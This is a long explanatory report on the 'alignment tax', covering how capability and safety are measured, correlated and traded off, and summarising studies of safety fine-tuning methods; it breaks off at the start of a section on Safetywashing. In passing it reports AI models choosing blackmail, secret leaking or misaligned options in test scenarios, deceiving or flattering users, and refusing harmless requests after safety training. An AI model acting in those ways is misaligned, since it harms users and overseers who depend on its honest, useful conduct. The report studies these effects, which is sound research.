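# The stability of the capability-safety trade-off and the evidence for an alignment tax

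## Three quantities that are all called a trade-off

In AI safety, the alignment tax, which some writers call the safety tax, is the capability a model loses through safety training, compared with the same model without that training. The models are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to write text of their own, and now also write code and operate other software. Discussions of the tax usually include a broader claim that capability and safety trade off, so that a model gains one at the expense of the other. The commercial worry is that if safety training makes a product worse, customers have a reason to buy from whichever company did less of it.

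People who say there is a trade-off between capability and safety cite three different measurements as evidence. Some compare different models, some follow one model through its training, and some compare a model with a version that never had safety training. These measurements can have opposite signs even when the models and tests are the same, and only the third measures an alignment tax.

### Scores, models and checkpoints

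A benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. A capability score is a model's result on one test of knowledge, reasoning or task success, or its combined result on several. Two common ones are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A safety score is a model's result on a test of safety-related behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime or resisting an attempt to trick it, expressed so that a higher score means safer behaviour.

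Reversing scores so that higher means safer matters because many safety tests count failures. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily models choose dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity and chemistry, and higher scores are worse. The paper subtracted each model's score from 100 before comparing it with a general capability rating, and found a correlation of about +0.10. Without the subtraction, the correlation would have been about −0.10, which a careless reader could have mistaken for a faint trade-off.

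It is more or less reasonable to speak of a single capability score, but harder to justify a single safety score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked the models so similarly that they hardly seemed to measure different things. But safety tests that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed only weakly about which models were better, and some pairs disagreed outright. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for refusing harmless ones. Desai and colleagues do not attribute these differences to bad test design, since safety may simply have many parts. Even so, a claim that safety falls as capability rises is incomplete unless it names the safety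 test.

Some safety tests also partly measure capability. One item in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, gives the statement that Maria and John often go to the gym together, followed by the question of who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't provide enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A positive correlation between capability and this kind of safety score is therefore close to a correlation between two measures of capability.

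Developers build these models in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and post-training makes it usable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes three post-training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for good outputs, for instance when a simple program confirms that a sum is right. Safety training is the part of post-training aimed at safety-related behaviour. It usually happens alongside training in following instructions, mathematics and code, which makes its own effect hard to isolate.

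A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer made with a similar recipe. Members of a family resemble each other, so ten models from one family provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole families, 31 in all, when they estimated their uncertainty. A model panel is the set of models used to compute a correlation. The evaluation setting is how a test is run: the prompt wording, answer format, sampling, scoring rule, software, and any tools or program around the model.

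Correlation itself comes in two common versions. Write $c_i$ and $s_i$ for the capability and safety scores of the $i$-th model, and $\bar c$ and $\bar s$ for the averages. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation runs from −1, where the points lie exactly on a falling straight line, to +1, where they lie exactly on a rising one. A value of 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks (best model, second-best and so on) instead of scores, so it measures only how closely the two orders agree. *PropensityBench* used Pearson's, and Desai and colleagues used Spearman's.

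Neither version measures how much capability changes with each point of safety. A correlation of −1 is equally consistent with losing ten points of capability for each point of safety gained or losing a hundredth of a point. Measuring the size of the loss requires a slope or a difference, in points.

### Where the phrase comes from

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and called the tax the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

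Yudkowsky's version concerns development time rather than the test scores of finished systems. His 2017 page *aligning adds time* compares a careful project building an aligned advanced AI with one that cuts every corner, assuming both have the same ideas and similar computing power. He proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He drew analogies from engineering, where most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding.

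*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the version of the trade-off that can be measured with a benchmark. It described the worry as a tax on performance, meaning that aligned models may be weaker than raw ones. Askell and colleagues gave the same models the same tests with and without a long prompt made of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. On coding tests, the small models did worse with the prompt and the two largest did better. A prompt is a light intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that heavier ones might well reduce performance. Later work kept the design of testing the same model with and without an alignment measure.

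Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) then separated three things that had been called an alignment tax: lost performance, money and effort, and delay before release. He guessed that the money and effort for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, came to 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. Only lost performance is an alignment tax under the opening definition. Leike measured it against an unaligned baseline. If the pretrained model scores $Z$ on some capability and the aligned model scores a lower $Z'$, there is a tax on that capability. If the aligned model scores higher, the tax is negative. He also suggested measuring the loss by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. A model that must produce two answers and keep the better one to match its old score has a tax of 100%.

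The choice of baseline can determine whether alignment appears to help or hurt. Leike reports that human raters on average preferred a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the raw GPT-3, with 175 billion. Alignment therefore looks like a very large benefit when the baseline is the raw model. But much of that benefit comes from learning to follow instructions, which a developer with no interest in safety would also want. To isolate the effect of safety training, the baseline has to be a model that had all the other post-training but no safety training.

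Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, complained that researchers had used the term informally for years, mostly for a before-and-after difference in benchmark scores, and proposed a mathematical definition. It treats a model's internal state as a point in a space of many dimensions, with safety as one direction in that space and each capability as another. Training can push the state only a limited distance. For a single capability, the tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle $\alpha$ between the two directions:

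$$\tau = \cos^2 \alpha$$

At a right angle $\tau$ is 0, and training can push toward safety without affecting the capability. When $\tau = 1$, the two directions are either opposite or the same, because squaring removes the sign. Young says that any gain in safety then requires a loss of capability, but this is true only when the directions are opposite. When they are the same, a push toward safety raises capability by the same amount. The rate measures how tightly safety and capability are linked inside a model, which is useful to know, but unlike the plain difference in scores, it cannot distinguish a tax from a bonus.

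### The three quantities

The between-model correlation is the correlation between capability and safety scores across a set of models, with one pair of scores per model. Someone choosing among available models can use it to see whether the more capable ones also tend to be safer.

The within-model association is how safety changes with capability across one model's checkpoints, measured relative to that model's average. This is the quantity that matters to a developer who is watching a training run and wants to know whether the model gets less safe as it gets better at mathematics.

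The effect of safety training on a model is the difference between a version with that training and a version without it. If the safety-trained version scores lower on capability, the difference is the alignment tax. Measuring it requires making both versions, or close approximations of them, and testing them in the same evaluation setting.

Strong evidence for one of these quantities can be poor evidence for another. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, uses a similar rule for reading studies, under which a study may be strong evidence of an intervention's effect but weak evidence that anything carries over to other models. With the alignment tax, the more common mistake is the converse, treating a correlation across models as strong evidence of an intervention's effect, because computing correlations over many models is much easier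 than making paired versions of one model.

### Nine invented checkpoints

Take three invented models, A, B and C, with three checkpoints each.

| Model | Capability at the three checkpoints | Safety at the three checkpoints | Average capability | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 45, 50 | 62, 60, 58 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 55, 60, 65 | 72, 70, 68 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 70, 75, 80 | 82, 80, 78 | 75 | 80 |

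The model averages lie on a rising straight line, with safety increasing by 10 points for every 15 points of capability, so the between-model correlation is +1. Within each model, the checkpoints lie on a falling straight line, with safety dropping by 2 points for every 5 points of capability, so the correlation is −1. Pooling all nine checkpoints regardless of model gives a Pearson correlation of about +0.87 and a Spearman correlation of +0.80.

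The numerator of Pearson's formula for the nine pooled points is 840, the sum of +900 from the differences between the models' averages and −60 from the movements within each model. The between-model part is larger because these three models are far apart. Suppose their averages were closer together, at 57, 60 and 63 for capability and 68, 70 and 72 for safety, while the movements within each model stayed the same. The between-model correlation would still be exactly +1 and the correlation within each model exactly −1, but the pooled correlation would be about −0.24. It would have changed only because the panel of models did, so the pooled correlation is rarely worth reporting without its two parts. Separating them properly in real data, with noise and uneven numbers of checkpoints, requires statistical models for repeated measurements.

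A buyer could rightly conclude from these averages that model C is both the most capable and the safest of the three, but the averages don't rule out an alignment tax. C's developer may have spent heavily on both computing power and safety staff. Both scores would then be high, but the safety work could still have lowered C's capability score by several points, and a comparison with rival models would not show this loss.

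The falling line within each model looks more like an alignment tax, but it doesn't establish one either, because the table leaves out what the developers did between checkpoints. Suppose they trained only on mathematics, and capability rose by 10 points while safety fell by 4. That is a real trade-off of a kind, and a reason to keep testing safety as training goes on, but an alignment tax is a loss of capability caused by safety training, and this run had none. Or suppose the checkpoints ran in the other order, and model A's capability fell from 50 to 40 while its developer was teaching it to refuse harmful requests. That would look very much like a ten-point tax. But further training on almost any narrow material can erode older skills, and model A might have lost eight of those ten points if it had been trained for just as long on writing recipes.

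Measuring the alignment tax requires a second version of each model, with the same pretraining and the same post-training except for the safety part, and the table doesn't include one. Model C, for example, has a capability score of 80 at its last checkpoint. If the version without safety training scored 83, the tax would be 3 points. If it scored 80, there would be no tax, and if it scored 78, safety training would have added 2 points. The nine pairs of scores are equally consistent with all three cases, so no statistic computed from those scores alone can show which is true.

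### What "stable" means

A relation between capability and safety is stable if it keeps the same sign, and roughly the same size, when the models, checkpoints or evaluation settings change. Distinguishing three grades of stability is useful because people often show only a low grade but argue as if they had shown a high one.

The lowest grade requires only that the sign stay the same, which means very little when the value is close to zero. The +0.10 in *PropensityBench*, for example, could easily turn negative if a few models were added to or removed from the panel.

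The next sense of stability is similar size. A correlation that goes from −0.8 to −0.1 keeps its sign but loses most of its practical meaning, as does a tax that is 6 points on one model and a fifth of a point on another. A correlation doesn't measure how large the loss is, so a claim of similar size should also give the slope or the difference in points.

The strongest claim is that the relation holds for models not yet tested, and most arguments about policy or future systems assume this without saying so. Testing it requires stating the expected result before collecting new models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They combined MMLU and GPQA into a capability score and compared it with a safety score from fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Over their original 21 models the Spearman correlation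 was −0.45, which looks like a trade-off, but over 19 models added later it was +0.07. The later models were added in two batches, with a correlation of +0.54 in the first six and +0.01 in the next thirteen. Before adding the second batch, Wang and colleagues predicted that the correlation over all the models together would be between −0.20 and +0.25, and it was −0.16.

The 95% interval for the change between the original panel and the full one ran from −0.25 to +0.78. This includes zero, so it would be too strong to say that the trade-off had vanished. The fair reading is that the −0.45 result never merited the highest grade, and that panels of about twenty models are too small to justify that grade. Smaller panels are even less reliable. In the same study, two safety tests (not a capability test and a safety test) had a correlation of −0.64 over the first seven models and +0.02 over eighteen.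 When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the eighteen, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

This report grades each of the three quantities separately. Safety training could lower the capability of every developer's models by exactly two points, year after year, while the between-model correlation swings between −0.45 and +0.07 with each new batch of releases. The correlation could also stay constant across a panel of models for which nobody has measured a tax.

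## The alignment tax as an effect of safety training

The simplest way to measure the alignment tax is to test a model before safety training, test it again afterwards in the same evaluation setting, and subtract. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax in essentially this way:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

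Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\Phi$ for its score on a set of general tests. A negative tax means that safety training raised the score. When safety training is the last stage, the model from just before it can serve as the version without safety training, so the comparison requires little more than an extra round of testing.

But the subtraction ignores how much safety the training achieved. A developer can get the tax down to zero by skipping safety training, or close to zero by doing very little of it. A tax is therefore only informative at a stated level of safety. Write $C_0$ for the capability score before safety training, and $C_m(s)$ for the best capability score that a training method $m$ can reach while bringing the safety score up to at least $s$. The tax is then a curve instead of a single number:

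$$T_m(s) = C_0 - C_m(s)$$

Two methods can be compared only at the same $s$. Based on their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend that researchers measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

Results from Sun and colleagues show why capability losses should be compared at the same level of safety. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 safety examples. Its score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 97.3, while its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions about the form of an answer, fell from 67.3 to 57.1. Averaging the parameters of the tuned model with those of the original cut the IFEval loss from 10.2 points to 3.3, but it also lowered the StrongReject score to 77.3, which removed about half of the safety gain.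 Another of their methods lost 7.0 points on IFEval with a StrongReject score of 94.8. It is unknown whether averaging would still lose less on IFEval at a StrongReject score of 95, since the averaged model reached only 77.3.

When results can't be compared at matched safety levels, the number of capability points lost per safety point gained is a rough substitute. Using this rate assumes that each safety point reduces capability by the same amount, which is probably false, since the last few harmful answers may be much harder to remove than the first.

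### Early measurements

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made GPT-3 worse on some public language tests, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. In RLHF, the reward comes from a second model fitted to human judgements of answers. Mixing in further updates on the original pretraining text reduced the losses but did not remove all of them. Since human raters liked the resulting answers no less, this was an early comparison of capability at a roughly fixed level of alignment.

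Whether the training lowered or raised capability depended on the size of the model. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the same kind of training to Anthropic models of several sizes. The small models lost capability on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt and did about as well as before on tests with them.

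Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, turned the single before-and-after number into a curve. They took a weighted average of the parameters before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 moves from the old model to the new one, and each value of $\lambda$ gives a pair of scores. Most techniques for preserving old skills also reduced the gains from RLHF. Plain averaging of the two models gave the best trade-offs of the methods tested, and averaging different layers in different proportions improved them further.

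None of these three papers isolates the effect of safety training. They measure the capability lost from training on human preferences, which favor useful answers as well as harmless ones.

### Three reasoning models and two safety datasets

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, came closer to isolating the effect of safety training by adding a stage that used only safety data. They tested three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. All three were built from Qwen-32B-Instruct but had learned to reason from different data.

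Huang and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to update all of each model's parameters on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, for five epochs (passes through the data). They used two versions of the answers. In DirectRefusal, a dataset they built, every answer is a refusal that opens with the same brief thought that the model should not answer. In SafeChain, the answers contain long reasoning written by another model. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that drew a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The capability tests were GPQA, MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and AIME24 (the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition).

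Before safety training, s1.1-32B had an average accuracy of 63.40 on the three tests and a harmful score of 60.4. DirectRefusal reduced accuracy to 32.49 and the harmful score to 0.8, while SafeChain reduced them to 56.31 and 30.8. The base model, without reasoning training, averaged 40.76, so DirectRefusal more than erased the accuracy gained from reasoning training. On MATH500, DirectRefusal reduced accuracy from 91.6 to 48.8, below the base model's 65.2.

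Such a steep fall suggests that the model had learned to stop reasoning as well as to refuse. Every DirectRefusal example has a one-line thought, so training on them for five epochs also gave the model practice in not reasoning. The experiment didn't include a dataset of harmless questions with equally short thoughts, which would have separated the two effects.

Huang and colleagues tested all three models on GPQA only. The last three columns below follow from their scores by subtraction and division.

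| Model | Safety data | GPQA before → after | Harmful score before → after | GPQA points lost | Harm points removed | GPQA points lost per harm point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 58.59 → 35.35 | 60.4 → 0.8 | 23.24 | 59.6 | 0.39 |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 58.59 → 51.52 | 60.4 → 30.8 | 7.07 | 29.6 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek | DirectRefusal | 55.56 → 40.40 | 50.7 → 6.3 | 15.16 | 44.4 | 0.34 |
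| DeepSeek | SafeChain | 55.56 → 54.55 | 50.7 → 42.1 | 1.01 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 49.49 → 34.85 | 29.5 → 1.2 | 14.64 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 49.49 → 41.41 | 29.5 → 30.5 | 8.08 | −1.0 | none |

The available rates range from 0.12 to 0.52, more than a factor of four, although the models share a base and a training recipe. Some of that spread is noise. The GPQA percentages are all multiples of 1/198, so the test had 198 questions, and the 1.01 points that the DeepSeek model lost with SafeChain amount to two questions. If the runs before and after safety training were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 5 points. The true figure is probably somewhat smaller, since both runs used the same questions. The DirectRefusal losses of 15 to 23 points are much larger than that, but the SafeChain losses are not, and the gaps between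 the individual GPQA rates are too small to draw conclusions from.

The mathematics scores are clearer evidence. On MATH500, s1.1 lost 42.8 points with DirectRefusal and 4.2 with SafeChain, which gives exchange rates between capability and safety of 0.72 and 0.14. With 500 problems, sampling error can't account for a gap that large. It also can't easily explain why the same DirectRefusal model has a rate of 0.72 on MATH500 and 0.39 on GPQA. The exchange rate therefore varies with the training data and the capability test, and a single figure for "the safety tax on reasoning models" would be an average over whichever datasets and tests researchers chose.

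Training on SafeChain never brought the harmful score below 30, while training on DirectRefusal always brought it to 7 or lower, so the two datasets can't be compared at the same level of safety. The results therefore don't show that SafeChain reduces capability less for the same safety. The right comparison would use a DirectRefusal checkpoint from early in training, with a harmful score near 30.

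The LIMO model trained on SafeChain is the oddest case in the table. It lost 8 points on GPQA, and its harmful score rose by one point, which is effectively no change on 1,000 questions. If the GPQA loss is real, training on that dataset reduced capability without improving safety. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also found no safety gain when they trained Qwen3-8B on SafeChain. Its average rate of harmful answers on three tests rose from 27.3% to 34.0%, while its reasoning average barely changed. Both models were already fairly safe for their class. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to imitate another model's answers drifts towards that model's level of safety, and so becomes less safe if it started higher.

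Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" under this sequence of training stages. Later methods show that this tax was much larger than it had to be, though they don't settle whether some tax is unavoidable in principle.

### Methods that lose little or nothing

Several newer methods start by identifying where the damage comes from. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for its source in individual neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. They found the neurons whose activity changed most during safety training and copied that activity into the model from before the training. Copying it for about 5% of the neurons restored 90% of the safety gain. The neurons that mattered for safety overlapped heavily with those that mattered for helpfulness, but the two needed different activity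 in the shared neurons. The neurons for reasoning were largely separate. If this holds for other models, safety and helpfulness compete for the same neurons, whereas a loss of reasoning is mostly a side effect of changing more of the model than necessary.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried changing less. They trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the same DirectRefusal data, but with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This freezes each weight matrix $W$, a large grid of parameters, and learns only a small addition to it:

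$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, so the addition can change a layer's output along at most $r$ directions. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. Full fine-tuning changed most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. With LoRA, $r = 1$ was enough to make the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did while keeping their reasoning close to the original level, with slight drops for the largest model on coding and small gains for the 7-billion-parameter one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested a checkpoint after every epoch and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning each method reached, which is close to comparing reasoning at a fixed level of safety.

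They also worked out a simplified linear model of when LoRA should succeed. Let $k$ be the number of directions that safety needs and $d$ the effective number of directions over which the old skill is spread. Provided $r \ge k$, the error that training adds to the old skill is at most roughly

$$C \cdot \frac{r-k}{d}$$

where $C$ is a constant. A skill spread over many directions barely notices a few stray changes, while a narrow one can suffer badly. So LoRA should protect complicated skills better than simple ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman checked this on a small model without reasoning training, using instruction-following tasks as the skill to preserve, and LoRA no longer offered a good compromise. The experiments by Sun and colleagues fit as well. When they put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization on safety data, its IFEval score fell from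 67.3 to 43.3. With LoRA it fell to 16.8, with StrongReject above 99 in both cases. The weak spot in the theory is $d$. Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume that reasoning is spread over more directions than instruction-following, which is reasonable, but they didn't measure it.

Sun and colleagues have a different remedy, which edits each training step. A gradient is the direction of parameter change that alters a given error fastest. They compute the gradient $g$ of the safety objective, along with gradients for small samples of general data on helpfulness and truthfulness. They then subtract from $g$ whatever part of it lies along those reference directions:

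$$\tilde g = g - U U^{\top} g$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference directions. A sufficiently small step along $\tilde g$ improves safety while leaving the error on the reference data unchanged. This is not guaranteed for larger steps or other data.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two-stage safety training cut the IFEval score from 64.3 to 51.9. With the projection, the score was 64.0, and the tax on following instructions fell from 12.4 points to 0.4. The comparison is fair because safety was nearly equal, with StrongReject at 97.1 with the projection and 95.5 without it. However, the projection increased the loss on MMLU from 1.4 points to 2.9.

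The headline figure in the same paper is less reliable. Sun and colleagues report that the projection raised the average gain over ten safety and capability tests from 19.7% to 33.0% on the Llama model. Recomputing that figure from the individual scores shows that it is the mean percentage change, so a small increase in a very low score can raise it substantially. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the share of correct answers rose from 0.3% without the projection to 3.3% with it. That change alone adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the entire reported improvement. Sun and colleagues themselves advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

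Fu and colleagues attribute the alignment tax to imitation. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy fixed answers that it might never have written itself, and it gives equal weight to every token (a word or word fragment) in them. Yet the model's choice between complying and refusing is mostly made within the first ten or so tokens. In their method, OPSA, the model writes its own answers during training and learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the model with an added instruction to be safe. The model has little to learn where the two already agree, so training mostly changes its predictions for the few tokens that determine whether it complies or refuses.

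The baselines for OPSA were SafeChain and ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains a model on fixed safe answers it generated itself. The safety score here combines three tests of harmful answers with two of over-refusal, and the reasoning score averages five tests of mathematics, science and code.

| Safety training | Qwen3-0.6B: safety | Qwen3-0.6B: reasoning | Qwen3-8B: safety | Qwen3-8B: reasoning |
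|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.78 | 51.72 | 83.28 | 84.04 |
| SafeChain | 71.00 | 39.05 | 79.29 | 84.26 |
| ThinkSafe | 82.69 | 44.32 | 96.08 | 83.31 |
| OPSA | 88.18 | 47.98 | 96.38 | 86.58 |

SafeChain reduced the small model's reasoning score by 1.13 points for each point of safety gained, ThinkSafe by 0.32 and OPSA by 0.13. The largest of these ratios is nearly nine times the smallest, even though the model, the tests and the source of the prompts were the same. The methods that improved safety more also reduced reasoning less, so they can be ranked without matching their safety levels.

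Across the five models in the study, OPSA changed the average reasoning score by between −3.7 and +2.5 points, with a mean change of −0.4. The gain for Qwen3-8B comes entirely from two coding tests, where its scores rose by 10.4 and 5.6 points. Its scores on the other three tests fell by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Qwen3-8B therefore shows no alignment tax on average, but its gains are too narrow to conclude that safety training improved its reasoning.

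The remaining low-tax results come from moving the safety work to a different stage of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the pretraining text. In scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, adding the documents reduced how often the model chose the misaligned one from 45% to 9%. On questions from sources the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

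Tice and colleagues trained a parallel model without the documents and gave both models the same post-training, because an intervention that runs throughout pretraining leaves no earlier model to compare against. The average over seven capability tests was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.45 for the one with the documents throughout. Two versions that received them only near the end of pretraining scored 0.47. Some individual tests showed larger differences. The model with the documents throughout scored 11 points lower than the ordinary model on each of two tests of everyday science and physical common sense, and both late versions scored 6 points lower on MMLU. Each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat any of them. Without repeats, a difference of two to four points could be a small tax or ordinary variation between runs.

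OpenAI found the opposite effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computing power. This is better than a before-and-after comparison because any further training changes a model. The model with the trait data did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests. It also gained 4.7 points on GPQA and 7.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. Its gains in competition mathematics and instruction-following were within the margin of error.

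A 7-point gain in software engineering (a tax of −7) is surprisingly large for a change to 5% of the data. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't explain it, and further pairs of runs would help show how much of it was due to chance. But chance would have to shift these results a long way in the other direction to produce a sizeable tax.

Researchers can also hold capability fixed and search for safety, which reverses the usual design. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to counter ten failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into misbehaving). They excluded any method that clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU, IFEval or a test of school mathematics. For every failure, the model trained with the agents' top-ranked method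 scored better than the untrained model on a safety test the agents had never seen.

The filter is loose, though, because a method failed only if the 95% interval for its score lay entirely below the interval for the original model. On a test of 1,000 questions with about half of the answers correct, each interval extends about 3 points either way, so a method could lose 6 points and still pass. The experiment is good evidence that large safety gains don't require large capability losses in small models, but ruling out a tax of two or three points would take a stricter filter.

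### Refusals scored as wrong answers

Most capability tests give no credit for a refusal. If safety training makes a model turn down harmless questions, its score falls even though it may know exactly as much as before. Let $a$ be the share of questions that the model answers and $p$ its accuracy on those, so that its score is $a \times p$. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, the tax splits into two parts:

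$$a_0p_0 - a_1p_1 = p_0(a_0-a_1) + a_1(p_0-p_1)$$

The first part comes from refusing more often and the second from answering less accurately. Suppose a model answers everything and gets 80% right, and after safety training it refuses a tenth of the questions but is still right on 80% of the rest. Its score drops from 80 to 72, and the entire 8-point tax is refusal. (The split is only approximate as a measure of skill if the model tends to refuse the hard questions or the easy ones.)

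Those 8 points are still an alignment tax, because safety training kept the model from fulfilling harmless requests. But the remedy is different, since a developer can correct how the model classifies harmful requests without teaching it any science.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran into this when they tested coding. The standard software for two popular coding tests begins the model's answer with a line saying that a Python script follows. Models that had undergone full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal often refused coding tasks, but this line pushed them into writing code, which raised their scores. It also made the original reasoning models skip their thinking, which lowered their scores. Both effects make the tax look smaller, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the line. They suspect it explains why SafeChain reported low coding scores before safety training and high ones after it. Fu and colleagues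 used SafeChain's coding protocol, which is another reason for caution about the coding gains for Qwen3-8B.

Capability exams can also miss refusals entirely. Their questions seldom look dangerous, so a model can refuse many harmless requests and still do well on every exam. After OPSA training, Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average rose slightly, from 71.4 to 72.0, but its refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts rose from zero to 21%. Fu and colleagues count these refusals against the safety score. Counting them as lost capability would show a substantial tax in the same data. OpenAI's trait training had a much smaller effect, raising refusals in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%.

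Jagadeesh and colleagues also show how to check whether refusals account for a result. They compared the models on 20 of their evaluations using only the questions that both had answered, and the model with trait training still did better on 19. They used this check on the alignment gains, but it would work just as well on a capability loss.

### Skills removed on purpose

A developer can also try to remove a skill on purpose. Tice and colleagues note that earlier work has shown that strict filtering of pretraining data can keep a model from learning chosen technical topics. For example, a developer might filter out material on cyberattacks to limit misuse, and the model might then score 80% on a hacking test instead of the 90% it would have scored otherwise.

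The developer wanted the hacking score to fall, and the intervention would have been more successful if it had fallen to 40%, yet simple subtraction counts the 10-point drop as an alignment tax. It makes sense to separate intended losses, in the skills a developer set out to remove, from collateral losses in everything else. Collateral losses here would include a decline in ordinary programming or in repairing the security holes that hackers exploit, neither of which the hacking score measures.

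The total alignment tax should include capabilities that the developer removed on purpose. A security firm that tests its clients' networks by attacking them, with permission, is left with a worse tool and might buy a different one, which is the commercial worry behind the idea of a tax. But intended losses aren't evidence that safety training does incidental damage. The distinction is only useful if, before training starts, the developer lists the skills it means to remove, because otherwise it could call any embarrassing result intentional.

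Removing a topic from the pretraining data can leave a model's other capabilities nearly intact. Tice and colleagues trained one version of their model with most discussion of AI removed, using a blunt filter that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%, and the average capability score fell from 0.49 to 0.48. This was a single run on a small model. Filtering out material on cyberattacks could easily reduce capabilities more, because hacking overlaps more with ordinary programming than stories about AI do with school mathematics.

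A test of dangerous skill can also mislead, because it can measure either capability or safety. If a model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%, that is a capability loss of 10 points, or a safety gain of 10 points if the scale is reversed so that higher means safer. An analyst who used this test to measure both would find a perfect trade-off, with an exchange rate of exactly one, for every model.

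## Correlation across different models

Between-model correlations are easy to compute from two leaderboards that list the same couple of dozen models, but they depend heavily on the choice of safety test and models. In one large 2024 study, the correlation between capability and safety ranged from about −0.9 to +0.9 across safety tests, on much the same set of models.

### A capability score from twelve benchmarks

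That study was *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety research. This concern is quite different from the alignment tax. To test their suspicion, they needed a single number for capability.

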